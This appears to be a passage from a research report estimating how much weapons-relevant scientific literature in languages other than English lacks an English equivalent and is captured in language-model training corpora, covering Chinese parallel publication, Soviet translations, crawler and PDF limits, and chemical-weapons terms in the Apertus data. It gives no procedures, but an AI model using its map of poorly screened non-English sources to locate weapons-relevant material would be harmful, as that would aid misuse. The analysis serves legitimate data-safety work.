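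The company's standard is the right one for weapons-relevant literature, because a text belongs in that category only if it helps with a specific step. Abstracts and reviews still matter, since readers can learn from them that the original exists and is worth translating. If the original is a recent patent, a machine can translate it in seconds.

An English equivalent is hardest to rule out when it is an independent rediscovery. The two papers have no author in common, may not cite each other and may use different terms for the same thing, so someone who looks only for translations or for English papers by the same people will miss it.

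### Chinese and English papers from the same projects

Parallel publication is easier to study at scale, because the two papers come from the same team. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the government's main funder of natural science and engineering, requires researchers to report every publication from a project, in any language, when the project ends. *The anglicization of science in China* (Li, Zheng and Ni, 2024) used these reports to compare what Chinese scientists publish in each language. Because the reports don't depend on an index such as Web of Science or OpenAlex, the data avoid most of the gaps that make other counts of Chinese papers unreliable.

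The researchers kept projects that the foundation approved from 2010 to 2015, and journal and conference papers from 2010 to 2020. That left 2,209,987 publications from 183,457 projects. Of the publications, 1,462,536 (66.2%) were in English and 747,451 (33.8%) were in Chinese.

English was most common in chemistry, at 83.8% of papers, followed by mathematics and physics at 79.9%. The share was about 60% in the health sciences, although more than 80% of papers on traditional Chinese medicine were in Chinese. Management science, which includes economics and sociology, had the lowest share, at 36.3%. Of the papers funded by the foundation's most prestigious grants, 79.3% were in English, compared with 41.4% for grants to institutions in less developed regions. This fits Xie and Freeman's view that the best Chinese work tends to go to international journals.

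Within a field, the share of papers in English can differ greatly between journals and conferences. In chemistry, over 80% of journal articles were in English, but only 40% of conference papers were. Li and colleagues suggest that chemists mostly present summaries at conferences and save full papers for journals. If so, many of the Chinese conference papers would contain little that is not also in English journal articles.

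In the sample, 53.4% of papers published in 2010 were in English, compared with 80.3% of those published in 2020. The increase was largest in the earth sciences, at 41.0 percentage points, and smallest in mathematics and physics, at 13.1. Part of the increase probably comes from how the sample was built. The 2010 papers all come from projects in their first year, while the 2020 papers come from projects that were ending or had ended, and Li and colleagues found that teams publish more in English as a project goes on. But newer projects also had a higher share of English papers at every stage, so there was also a real shift towards English.

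Researchers with this funding publish in English more than Chinese researchers as a whole do. According to official figures cited in the study, Chinese researchers published about 452,000 papers in domestic journals in 2020, mostly in Chinese, and about 553,000 in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, mostly in English. That same year, the government began to discourage universities from judging researchers by that index, so the trend may have slowed or reversed since.

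The language labels can also be wrong, because Li and colleagues assigned them by running a detection program on the titles that researchers had entered. If a researcher entered the English title of a Chinese paper, the study counted the paper as English. Li and colleagues checked 400 of the results by hand and found no errors, but they were checking only the language of the title.

### Comparing titles across languages

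To find parallel publications, Li and colleagues looked for Chinese and English papers from the same project with nearly the same title. They worked in four steps:

1. They paired every Chinese title in a project with every English title in it. This produced 8,085,117 pairs from 117,097 projects.
2. They used a small language model to turn each title into a vector, a list of 384 numbers. The model first computes a vector for each token, taking the surrounding words into account, and then pools these into one vector for the whole title. Its developers had trained it on paraphrases in more than 50 languages, so titles with similar meanings get similar vectors even if one is in Chinese and the other in English.
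3. They measured how closely the two vectors in each pair, **a** and **b**, point in the same direction. The measure is cosine similarity, cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖), which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.
4. They counted a pair as highly similar if the score was above 0.8.

The cutoff of 0.8 came from a separate test. The researchers drew 5,000 pairs from across the whole range of cosine scores, because a simple random sample would have contained hardly any close matches. They had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, rate each pair from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar). The ratings and the cosine scores put the pairs in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.814.

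They then looked for the cutoff that best separated the pairs GPT-4 had called "very similar" from the rest. They measured the separation by Gini impurity, which is normally 0 if each side of a cutoff contains only one kind of pair and 0.5 if both sides are an even mixture. The lowest impurity was 0.15, at a cutoff of 0.8.

About 0.4% of all pairs scored above 0.8. These pairs involved 3.0% of the Chinese papers and 2.0% of the English ones, or roughly 21,000 papers in each language. The comparison covered almost 95% of the Chinese papers, because the rest came from projects with nothing in English.

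Titles are weak evidence that two papers report the same study, so the method can both make false matches and miss real ones. Two papers on the same alloy at different temperatures may have almost identical titles and different results. A team may also give the English version of a paper a new title to suit a foreign journal. The number of missed matches could be large, because over 8 million pairs scored below the cutoff. If only one in 1,000 of those pairs were the same study, the method would have missed about 8,000 pairs, a quarter as many as it found. The GPT-4 test sampled pairs evenly across scores, so 0.8 is a good cutoff for those 5,000 pairs but may not be for the full set, where low scores are far more common.

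Li and colleagues repeated the analysis using both titles and abstracts for the 20,726 Chinese and 36,643 English papers that had usable abstracts, and got similar results. This makes it less likely that short titles alone explain the low figure, though nobody compared the full texts.

### Why 3.0% is not the share with an English equivalent

Li and colleagues conclude that papers in the two languages make "unique contributions rather than repetitive content". That reasonably answers the complaint they were testing, that Chinese scientists publish everything twice to lengthen their publication lists. It does not show that 97% of Chinese papers contain knowledge that is unavailable in English.

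The study covers only one degree of equivalence, parallel publication within a single project. Its 3.0% figure would not include an English version that the same team published under a later grant, or a long English article that combined three short Chinese papers under a title resembling none of theirs. It would also not include cases where another team, in China or elsewhere, had published the same result in English years before.

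The share of Chinese papers that have an English equivalent is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

where *p* is the share with a parallel paper in English and *r* is the share of the remaining papers whose content is available in English in some other way. With *p* at 3.0%, the answer is 51.5% if *r* is one half and 90.3% if *r* is nine tenths. The study therefore says very little about the total, which depends almost entirely on *r*.

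To estimate *r*, specialists would have to sample Chinese papers and search the whole English literature for the content of each one. The value of *r* is probably high for routine work, because Chinese scientists read the English literature closely, and a student who applies a well-known method to a local material adds one data point to knowledge already in English. There is less reason to expect a high *r* for papers with unusual practical detail, which matter most here.

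The 3.0% figure may also be too high. Two papers with highly similar titles share a topic, but the English one may leave out details that a reader would need, as the parallel article on apples might.

Li and colleagues also checked which version came out first. In 37.0% of the highly similar pairs, both papers appeared in the same year, compared with 25.7% of all pairs. When the years differed, the Chinese paper more often came first, except in information science and management science. English-language journals may take longer to publish, or authors may need more time to write in English, but Li and colleagues tested neither explanation. Either way, some Chinese papers that lack an English equivalent today will have one in a year or two.

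### Bird flu in pigs

Such a delay matters more for some subjects than for others. In January 2004 researchers in China reported in a Chinese-language veterinary journal that pigs in the south-east of the country had carried H5N1 bird flu in 2003. The strain was then spreading through poultry in south-east Asia, and by late August Vietnam and Thailand had reported 37 human cases, 26 of them fatal. Infected pigs worried virologists because pigs also catch human flu, so the two kinds of virus could mix. A second paper, published in May, covered pigs from other places.

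The World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) learned of the findings only on 20 August, as Cyranoski (2004) reported in *Bird flu data languish in Chinese journals*. Chen Hualan, one of the authors, presented them that day at an international conference in Beijing. WHO wrote that same day in *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) that natural infection of pigs with H5N1 "has not been previously reported", although the first paper had been out for seven months. Both agencies then hurried to get the papers translated.

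Only the abstract was in English. The trade news site eFeedLink (2004) described the journal as a Chinese periodical with short English abstracts, and Cyranoski quotes the end of the January abstract, which called for "urgent attention" to pandemic preparedness. The abstract would have been enough to alert an agency that mainly needed to know that pigs were infected, if anyone there had seen it.

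Language explains only part of the delay. The FAO said China had not officially reported the disease in pigs, according to CIDRAP News' *China confirms avian flu in pigs, but clarification needed* (2004). The agriculture ministry replied that the 2003 finding had been public since early in the year. It had, but publishing in a specialist journal is a poor substitute for telling the agencies directly. An official report would have reached them in January whatever language the researchers wrote in.

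The meaning of the finding also remained unclear after it was translated. The ministry confirmed the 2003 infections but denied any in 2004. A few days later, Chinese officials said that research had reached "no clear conclusion" about H5N1 in pigs, according to CIDRAP News' *China says no pigs currently carry avian flu virus* (2004).

A seven-month delay in translation matters a great deal during an outbreak, but it barely affects the usefulness of a laboratory procedure. A late translation of a weapons-relevant procedure is therefore nearly as good a substitute for the original as a prompt one.

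### Translating Soviet journals

During the Cold War, the United States paid for English versions of Soviet scientific literature in bulk. American scientists worried that this literature was growing and that few of them could read it. A 1948 study found that a third of scientific papers not in English were in Russian, and in 1947 only 17 American high schools taught the language. These figures come from *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (Physics Today, 2017), which draws on a history by Michael Gordin.

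The National Science Foundation and the Atomic Energy Commission set up a translation centre that began with articles from Russian journals (*Scientific translations*, Physics Today, 1953). In 1955 the American Institute of Physics used a grant from the foundation to start translating the main Soviet physics journal from cover to cover. Translations of other journals followed. A private company, Consultants Bureau, did much of the work and paid its translators $4 per thousand words when the usual rate was $12.

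Demand was strong enough for many of the translated journals to cover their own costs. By January 1965, 19 of them no longer needed National Science Foundation money, according to the National Academies' *Journals Translated with National Science Foundation Support*. Most were in physics and metallurgy, but several covered biology.

In 1966 an expert committee reported that the English issues came out 15 to 26 weeks after the Russian issue arrived, according to the National Academies' *The Crucial Problems of Translation*. Translation and editing took only about half of that time. The main physics journal had grown from 1,500 pages a year to 4,500 by 1965, so delays of that length would have left between 1,300 and 2,250 pages waiting for an English version at any moment.

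Researchers also tried to automate translation. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Georgetown's machine translation programme became the largest in the world, according to *The dostoevsky machine in Georgetown* (2016), but the 1966 committee concluded that human translators were much cheaper, and most funding for the field soon ended.

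The committee doubted that so much translation was worthwhile. It cited a 1962 experiment, described in the National Academies' *Regarding a Possible Excess of Translation*, in which the editors of American journals sent translated Soviet articles to their usual referees. The referees would have accepted 31% of the articles from a physiology journal, 23% from a biophysics journal and 76% from a cancer journal. In a survey that year, American chemists preferred English abstracts, regular reviews and translations of single articles on request. Only half as many wanted cover-to-cover translation as wanted translation on request.

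The committee recommended translating fewer articles routinely and more on request. That saves money, but scientists can only request articles they have heard of. The chemists' preferences make sense together, because abstracts and reviews lead readers to the articles worth translating. The bird flu case shows that this system fails when nobody reads the abstracts.

Translation programmes published full English versions of the Soviet articles in the journals they covered, so a count of articles in Russian greatly overstates how much is available only in Russian. Gordin suggests that the translations even helped make English the main language of science, because a physicist in India or China could follow both American and Soviet research by learning only English.

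The translations covered Soviet literature unevenly because publishers chose journals that enough libraries would buy. One research organisation in the Defense Department complained that the available translations did not cover its technical areas deeply enough, and that it constantly had to request more articles and Soviet patents. Theses, institute reports and minor journals were even less likely to find enough buyers. The Soviet literature that remains only in Russian is therefore probably the less prominent part.

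### Ufimtsev and the stealth aircraft

The best-known Soviet text that helped an American weapons project is a book on radar waves by the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, which contributed to the development of stealth aircraft. Stealth aircraft are not biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so the case is only an analogy, but it is useful because the work reached English in several ways and at different times.

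Ufimtsev worked at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, where his task was to calculate how complicated objects such as missiles and aircraft scatter radar waves. A radar wave sets up electric currents on a metal surface, and those currents send waves back. The standard method, physical optics, treats each point of the surface as part of an endless flat sheet. That works badly near sharp edges. Ufimtsev kept the standard result and added a correction for the extra current near each edge, which he estimated from the known exact solution for a wedge:

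*U*(total) = *U*(physical optics) + *U*(edges)

In *50 Лет Физической Теории Дифракции (ФТД)*, a lecture on the theory's first 50 years, Ufimtsev (2018) recounts a comparison with experiment in which the standard method gave values up to 1,000 times too small, while the corrected method fitted reasonably well.

He published the central idea in a Soviet journal in 1957 and a book-length account in Moscow in 1962. English versions appeared in stages:

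| Year | What appeared in English | Degree of equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | At least one of his articles, in a translated Soviet journal | Full translation of a part |
| 1963 | A paragraph on his conference talk, in another translated journal | Summary in a review |
| 1971 | The whole book, from the US Air Force | Full translation |

Tartakovskii's *Second All-Union Symposium on Wave Diffraction* (1963), a survey of more than 120 talks, includes a paragraph on Ufimtsev's work. It mentions which objects he had studied and that he combined established mathematics with physical reasoning. A specialist could tell from the paragraph that the work was relevant to radar, but nobody could have used it to calculate anything because it contains none of his formulas.

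In the United States, Joseph Keller developed a related theory, the geometrical theory of diffraction, and published it in English at about the same time. It describes waves from an edge as rays. Ufimtsev regards Keller's formulas as a special case of his own and points out that they give infinite values in some places, such as where rays come to a focus. One of the two men therefore rediscovered at least part of the other's work. Ufimtsev notes in the introduction to *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962) that others had published on similar problems at roughly the same time, mostly with different methods.

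Part of the theory had an English equivalent from 1958, but an aircraft designer who wanted the complete method, with worked results for discs, cylinders and cones, had to read Russian or wait for the Air Force translation in 1971.

The translation came from the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division and was open to the public from the start. Engineers at the aircraft maker Northrop had asked for it, according to *#BookReview*, a review of Peter Westwick's history of stealth on From Balloons to Drones. Its rival Lockheed used it too. In a memoir passage quoted in *History of Stealth Aircraft* (Greenspun, 2016), Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret design group, recalled that a colleague had found the method deep inside a dense Russian paper from nine years earlier. Nine years is the gap between the Moscow edition and the translation, but the stealth programme began only in 1974, 12 years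 after the book came out, so Rich or his colleague may have mixed up the two intervals.

The book's importance is harder to judge. Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, calls it a major contribution and writes that the American teams, especially Northrop's, recognised it as a breakthrough. But he also describes two decades of American research on radar scattering, much of it at universities in Michigan and Ohio, and a group of theorists that Northrop had employed since the early 1960s. The designers also needed fast computers to run the calculations and keep awkwardly shaped aircraft stable in flight, and factory workers who could build the aircraft to unusually fine tolerances. The translation probably made the calculations more accurate and saved the designers some time, but it was useful because they already had almost everything else they needed.

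Soviet engineers could read the original nine years before the translation appeared. Ufimtsev recalls that his institute used the theory to calculate radar reflections from ballistic missiles, while the Americans applied it to aircraft.

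## What web crawls and training corpora capture

A text that exists only in Russian must be in the training corpus for a language model to learn from it. Suppose the agricultural institute that dried the apple slices posts its paper as a PDF on its website. A crawler has to find the file, have permission to fetch it and download all of it. The corpus builders then have to extract the text and identify it as Russian, and the text has to pass filters for quality and duplicates. The paper can be lost at any of these steps, and most of them are more likely to exclude scientific papers in other languages than ordinary English web pages.

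### Finding and fetching the file

Common Crawl, the non-profit whose archives supply most open corpora, releases a new crawl about once a month. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Foppiano, Paris and Çelikkanat, 2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), including 479 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Each crawl is a sample of the web, so a page that one crawl misses may appear in another.

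Crawlers discover most pages by following links. In older crawls, Common Crawl went up to six links deep from the home pages of prominent sites and added extra starting points in less-represented languages. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English, and has asked volunteers for the addresses of sites in other languages. If readers can reach a paper only by typing a query into a database, a crawler has no link to follow. A configuration error at Common Crawl also kept some two-level country domains out of certain crawls between September 2022 and October 2023. Many Japanese and Chinese universities use such domains, though theirs may not have been affected.

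A site's owner can state in a file called robots.txt what crawlers may copy. Well-behaved crawlers, including Common Crawl's, read this file before fetching anything and follow it. Corpus builders can also apply opt-outs after the crawl. Apertus's developers removed data from sites that had opted out of AI crawlers by January 2025, according to *Getting Your Indices in a Row*. An openly readable paper can therefore be in one corpus and missing from another built from the same crawl.

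A crawler may be able to collect paywalled articles, though a login normally stops it. Some news sites send the whole article and rely on a script in the reader's browser to hide it, so a crawler that doesn't run the script gets the text. In November 2025 *The Atlantic* reported that Common Crawl's archives hold millions of articles that readers usually have to pay for, according to PPC Land's *common crawl supplies paywalled content to ai companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl called several of the magazine's claims false and misleading. This loophole probably matters little for academic databases such as CNKI, which normally send the full text only to subscribers.

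### Long PDFs

Common Crawl keeps only the beginning of a file that exceeds its size limit. The limit was 1 MiB (about a million bytes) until March 2025, when it rose to 5 MiB. Ordinary web pages rarely reach either limit, but PDFs with scanned pages, pictures or embedded fonts often do.

Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured how much text the limit removes. He used a 2021 crawl whose truncated PDFs other researchers had downloaded again in full, so he could compare the fragments with the originals. The limit had truncated 23.06% of the 7.9 million PDFs, but those files held 63.08% of the text. Documents of more than 50 pages, a length most doctoral theses exceed, made up 5.00% of the files and held 53.53% of the text.

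The fragments are nearly useless, because a PDF normally keeps the index to its own contents at the end of the file. Two widely used programs recovered 11.4% and 1.4% of the text in the truncated files. The share of all text that a corpus builder loses is

loss = *E* × (1 − *r*)

where *E* is the share of text in truncated files and *r* is the share of it that the program recovers. With *E* at 63.08%, the loss is about 56% with the better program and 62% with the other.

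The current limit would still cut 5.94% of the same files, which hold 30.19% of the text. When Foppiano cut large files at 5 MiB, the programs recovered 13.2% and 2.4% of the text in those files, which implies a loss of roughly 26% to 29% of the total text. He did not break the results down by language, but scanned documents are especially large, so older theses and journals, including Soviet ones, have probably lost more text than recent papers that were created digitally.

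A developer can get around the limit by downloading the truncated files again, if they are still online. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did this for FinePDFs, the largest public corpus made only of PDFs, which draws on 105 crawls from 2013 to February 2025. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) reports that the company tried to download 303 million files again and received 162 million, of which 137 million were PDFs. More than half of the truncated files therefore could not be recovered. Success rates were much lower for older crawls because so many links no longer worked.

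PDFs make up only about 0.6% of what Common Crawl collects, and for years developers of open corpora ignored them. Developers now train on FinePDFs, which contains 475 million documents and about 3 trillion tokens. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an Italian model whose training data included the Italian part of FinePDFs. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes a model for classifying and searching text in 46 languages. In one late training stage, 38% of its text came from PDFs, because they are the main source of long documents in most languages. Assessments made before about 2025 therefore probably understate how many papers and theses new models are trained on.

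### Turning the file into usable text

A PDF consists mostly of drawing instructions, such as "put this character here", so a program has to work out which characters form a word and which column comes first. If the pages are scans, the file has no characters, and an OCR (optical character recognition) program has to read them from the image. OCR needs expensive chips, so Hugging Face trained a small classifier to decide which files needed it and sent the rest through a program that doesn't use OCR. If the classifier wrongly sends a scanned thesis to that program, little or no text comes out.

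The extracted text may be wrong in the details most important to someone repeating a procedure. Hugging Face found that tables were often broken, with misaligned columns or missing headers. Its OCR program also generated fluent but false paragraphs for some pages that were blank or contained only pictures. This affected about 0.1% of pages, and Hugging Face removed the cases it found, but a wrong number in the middle of a real page is much harder to notice than text generated for an empty one.

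The next step, language identification, is unusually difficult for scientific text. Hugging Face's detector performed poorly on pages with tables or many symbols, so the company temporarily removed the tables and skipped the symbol-heavy pages. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test set for language detectors, includes a Chinese bibliography entry, with a string of section numbers, that a detector had labelled Hebrew. Hugging Face lists 1,753,020 documents in FinePDFs as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, and only 1,347,099 as Persian, but it regards the Dagbani label as unreliable. Another 312,868 documents are labelled Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, and some of them may well be Persian.

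A wrong label matters because developers select text by language. A developer who wants Persian text takes only the files labelled Persian, and one building an English corpus such as Dolma drops nearly everything not labelled English.

Quality filters can exclude research in any language. Hugging Face also offers an educational version of FinePDFs, which keeps the best-scoring 10% of documents in each language. The scores measure usefulness for teaching from primary to grade school, and the top marks require that the concepts "aren't too advanced for grade school students", so an excellent doctoral thesis could easily be excluded. The full version filters for quality only in English, where a model removes spam. A Russian thesis is therefore more likely to reach a model trained on the full version. The *ModernELECTRA* developers used the educational version first and added the full version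 only where the educational one ran out.

Deduplication does less damage, since it normally leaves one copy. Hugging Face treats each document as a set of short word sequences and measures the similarity of two documents *A* and *B* as

*s* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Comparing every pair directly would take far too long. The program instead computes 32 groups of 10 numerical fingerprints for each document, and flags two documents as duplicates if all 10 fingerprints in any group match. The probability of that is

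1 − (1 − *s*¹⁰)³²

which is about 3% when *s* is 0.5 and 97% when *s* is 0.8. A thesis and a journal article that share half their word sequences would almost always both survive. A Russian paper and its English translation share hardly any, so the existence of a translation does not cause the program to delete the original.

### Language shares in Common Crawl

The most widely quoted figures on languages in training data come from the start of this process. For each crawl, Common Crawl publishes the percentage of pages in each language. Its detection program can name up to three languages per page, but the percentages use only the main one (Common Crawl, 2024). They also cover only HTML pages, not PDFs.

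In the July 2026 crawl, 40.58% of HTML pages were in English and 0.70% in Persian, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports 5.72% for Japanese and 4.99% for Chinese in the March crawl. The most recent figure for Russian is 6.5%, from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), which appeared in February and so describes a slightly older crawl.

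The table compares these figures with each language's share of FinePDFs and with an estimate for the whole web from *www state of multilingualism* by OBDILCI, an observatory that studies languages on the internet.

| Language | HTML pages in Common Crawl | Documents in FinePDFs | Tokens in FinePDFs | Pages on the whole web (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40.6% | 43.6% | 40.8% | 20.1% |
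| Russian | 6.5% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Japanese | 5.7% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| Chinese | 5.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 19.0% |
| Persian | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The July crawl held 2.14 billion pages, so even Persian's 0.70% share is about 15 million pages. Most of these are not scientific papers, which usually appear online as PDFs. If a Russian journal puts an abstract on a web page with a link to the PDF, the language statistics include the abstract page but not the paper.

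The shares are also a poor guide to what exists online. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) points out that Common Crawl's statistics describe the released crawl and do not model the wider web. If OBDILCI is roughly right, the Chinese share of Common Crawl is about a quarter of the Chinese share of the web, while the English share is about double. But OBDILCI's estimates are indirect and very uncertain. Its figure for Chinese is only 2.77% when it uses a list of the million most visited sites.

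The PDF columns are more relevant to scientific literature, and the languages rank quite differently in them. Japanese has more than six times as many PDFs as Chinese, although the two have similar numbers of web pages. Russian has about half as many PDFs as Japanese but more text, because the average Russian file contains about 9,000 tokens and the average Japanese one 3,700. Part of that difference may come from how the tokeniser splits the two scripts. Most of these PDFs are not research, and they include manuals, minutes of meetings, forms and government reports.

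### Open and closed national platforms

Differences between national publishing platforms could explain part of the gap between Japanese and Chinese. On an open platform, each paper has its own page and a file that anyone can download, so a crawler can capture the file if the owner permits crawling and the file is not too large. On a closed platform, anyone can typically see the title and abstract, but only subscribers can read the full paper. Open and closed platforms may look the same in the HTML statistics because each contributes one page per paper.

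Web crawls have a fairly good chance of capturing recent Russian and Japanese theses, because both countries now expect institutions to put the full text online. They have almost no chance of capturing older theses that readers can open only in a library. Iran makes 20 pages of a thesis public immediately, and a crawler would usually get the introduction and perhaps the literature review from them, but seldom the procedure.

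CNKI's restrictions are consistent with the low Chinese share in FinePDFs, but they may not be the main cause. Chinese organisations may publish more on web pages and in apps and less as PDFs, or their sites may be slow or unreachable for crawlers abroad. A paper on a closed platform can also still end up in a crawl, because authors post copies on their own pages and users upload documents to file-sharing sites. These copies are hard to count because nobody has a list of them.

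### A test on German university websites

The closest thing to a direct measurement of capture is *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026), which processed 26 special crawls of German university websites made between 2012 and 2025. It checked how many of the German-language documents also appeared in three large German corpora, two of them derived from Common Crawl.

Of all the documents, 88% had no near-duplicate in any of the three corpora. For PDFs alone, the figure was about 82%, so the general corpora contained roughly one in six of the German PDFs that a crawler devoted to universities had found. Each of the specialized university crawls reached only about half of the university pages open to crawlers.

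The 82% figure does not measure how much German science general corpora miss. The collection largely leaves out repositories, where universities keep many of their papers and theses, because its operators removed such sites from the crawl. About a third of the German PDFs were not academic research. The method can also miss matches or suggest false ones. Like most such figures, the 82% counts documents rather than text, a practice that Foppiano criticises. Some of the missing documents may have been in Common Crawl until a filter removed them.

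The general corpora also contain much research that the specialized crawls missed. The German part of FinePDFs has 42.6 billion tokens of academic text, compared with 34.0 billion in the PDFs that Idahl and colleagues collected, and the two approaches mostly find different documents. Leading AI companies run their own crawlers and could combine both approaches, so their corpora may hold far more research than any open corpus.

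German universities are also a favourable case because their websites are open, well linked and in a language that crawlers cover well. Crawlers probably capture less of Chinese or Iranian academic websites, but these studies include no comparable test of them.

### Licences, libraries and pirated books

Some text reaches developers without being crawled. In 2024, the academic publishers Taylor & Francis and Wiley disclosed deals to supply content for AI training. Most of what they publish is in English. A Chinese developer could make a similar deal with a domestic database and obtain papers that no foreign crawler can open. Such contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders would have difficulty telling whether a model was trained on the papers.

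Libraries are another source, although copyright limits what they can offer. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a collection that includes digitised public-domain books and newspapers. The collection has 1.9 billion tokens of Russian books, compared with 27.2 billion of Latin books and 110.8 billion of French newspapers. Books out of copyright are mostly old, so they contain little modern science. Japan's national library has scanned doctoral theses that would be far more relevant, but crawlers cannot reach most of them.

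Developers have also used pirated books. In 2025 an American judge found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million of them, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. The settlement covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office, so the list of eligible works is almost no help in estimating how many of the downloaded books were in Russian or Chinese. Pirated collections cover textbooks and monographs better than theses or institute reports. They could therefore give a model solid technical knowledge in Russian without including much of the grey literature.

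Literature in other languages can enter a supposedly all-English corpus through translation. A 2021 audit of C4, an English corpus derived from Common Crawl, found that Google's patent site supplied more text than any other website. Some of that text had been machine-translated from patents filed in other languages, and the language filter kept it because it was already in English when it was crawled. Models have been trained on translated foreign patents for years.

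### Chemical-weapons terms in the Apertus data

None of these figures is specific to weapons-relevant text. The nearest evidence comes from *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, which describes a searchable index of 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens in the training data for the language model Apertus. The index lists the documents in which each word appears. Outsiders can rarely check a model's training data at this scale.

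The researchers searched for 17 terms connected with chemical weapons and explosives, in English and several other languages. They found at least one term in about 220,000 Portuguese documents and 40,000 Serbo-Croatian ones. Most hits came from common chemicals with many ordinary uses, but they also found substantial counts outside English for rare terms they regard as unequivocally connected with making chemical weapons. They conclude that developers need to curate training data in every language.

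That conclusion is reasonable, and the result is good evidence that weapons-related vocabulary survives in the non-English part of a real corpus, but much weaker evidence that instructions do. A document can contain a rare chemical name because it is a history book, a news report, a safety notice or a list of banned substances. Treaties and European regulations repeat such lists in many languages, which could account for a good part of the rare terms. The researchers reported raw counts and did not classify the documents they came from.

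The counts may also include the same document several times. For some of the larger languages, the builders of one source dataset removed duplicates, then put back up to eight copies of good documents. Counting these copies is a sensible way to estimate exposure, because repetition helps a model learn, but it overstates the number of different texts.

In other respects the search probably found too little. The 17 search terms cover a small part of chemistry and no biology, and a text can describe a substance by a formula, a trade name or a local name. The index is also mainly web page text, so it leaves out most papers and theses in PDF form. The researchers chose languages that people are likely to use in Switzerland, such as Spanish, Portuguese and Dutch. Chemical names in these languages often closely resemble the English ones, so the result is a poor guide to Chinese, Russian, Japanese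 or Persian text.

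## Estimating how much is absent from English and present in a corpus

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many weapons-relevant documents in a training corpus have no English equivalent. The Apertus index gives only raw word counts. O'Brien and colleagues know how many documents their filter removed but did not measure how often it was right on the real training data, because labelling enough documents would have been too hard.

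An estimate is possible in principle, and several surveys of English text show roughly how to make one and what can go wrong.

### Similar surveys in English

The closest precedent is a search for extremist speech rather than weapons-relevant text. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) had four language models each judge the same 200,000 random documents from the English corpus Dolma against three definitions of extremism. The number of flagged documents ranged from 195 to 1,356 depending on the model and definition, and still ranged from 195 to 680 without the least consistent model.

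Another model rechecked the flags, and Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, read 30 of the texts that passed. Ten were extremist and six were hate speech. The researchers concluded that about half of the rechecked flags were right, which gives roughly 100 documents in the sample, or 1 in 2,000. At that rate, Dolma's roughly 5 billion documents, excluding code, would contain about 2.5 million such texts, or 250,000 if the estimate is ten times too high.

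Two surveys cover biology. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) screened 52,713 English-language preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2024 and 2025. A search for listed terms matched 4.5% of them, and the language model GPT-4.1 scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent matches. The model flagged 11.4% of these as "dual-use research of concern", an American policy category for research that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. If those 1,000 were typical of the matches and the search missed nothing, about 0.5% of all the preprints belong in the category.

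That 0.5% is a poor estimate of the share of papers that are weapons-relevant. Abstracts seldom contain enough detail to help with a specific step, and experts did not check the flags on a large scale. The scores also depended heavily on the model used. GPT-4.1 gave the screened papers an average of 1.16 out of 5, while a second model gave them 0.19.

Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, relied more on experts. They looked for experiments that make pathogens more or less able to cause disease. They used dates and subject tags to select 159,227 candidates from PubMed, which they describe as holding about 37 million English-language biomedical records. A classifier then found about 7,000 relevant papers. Experts labelled samples and estimated that the classifier had caught 80% of the relevant papers and that 58% of the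 papers it flagged were relevant. If 7,000 is the raw number of flags, the corrected total is 7,000 × 0.58 / 0.80, or about 5,100. About a quarter of these papers deal directly with vaccines, so many are not weapons-relevant.

Journal editors seem to rarely encounter dual-use work. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey in which 5.8% of the 155 life-science journals that replied had reviewed a dual-use manuscript in the previous five years. This may be an undercount, because editors can't report manuscripts they don't recognise as dual-use. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term.

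### The formula

The number of documents that are weapons-relevant, absent from English and present in a corpus is

*N* × *h* × *u* × *c*

where *N* is the number of documents in a publication system, such as a national journal database, *h* is the share of them that are weapons-relevant, *u* is the share of those that have no English equivalent, and *c* is the share of those that the corpus has captured.

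Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose *N* is 10,000,000, *h* is 0.05%, *u* is 60% and *c* is 5%:

- 10,000,000 × 0.05% = 5,000 weapons-relevant documents
- 5,000 × 60% = 3,000 without an English equivalent
- 3,000 × 5% = 150 captured

If *c* is 30% instead, the answer is 900. Neither number is an estimate for any real system. The value of *h* matches the rate of extremist text in Dolma only by coincidence.

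Each share has to be measured within the group left by the previous step, even though figures for all documents are much easier to get. For example, Li and colleagues found closely matching English titles for only 3% of Chinese papers, but that figure covers every subject, so it does not justify setting *u* at 97%.

The same mistake with *c* can be just as serious. Suppose that the 5,000 weapons-relevant documents consist of 2,000 articles in open journals and 3,000 theses on a closed platform (these numbers are also invented):

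| | Weapons-relevant | No English equivalent | Capture rate | Captured, no English equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 2,000 | 300 | 41% | 123 |
| Theses | 3,000 | 2,700 | 1% | 27 |
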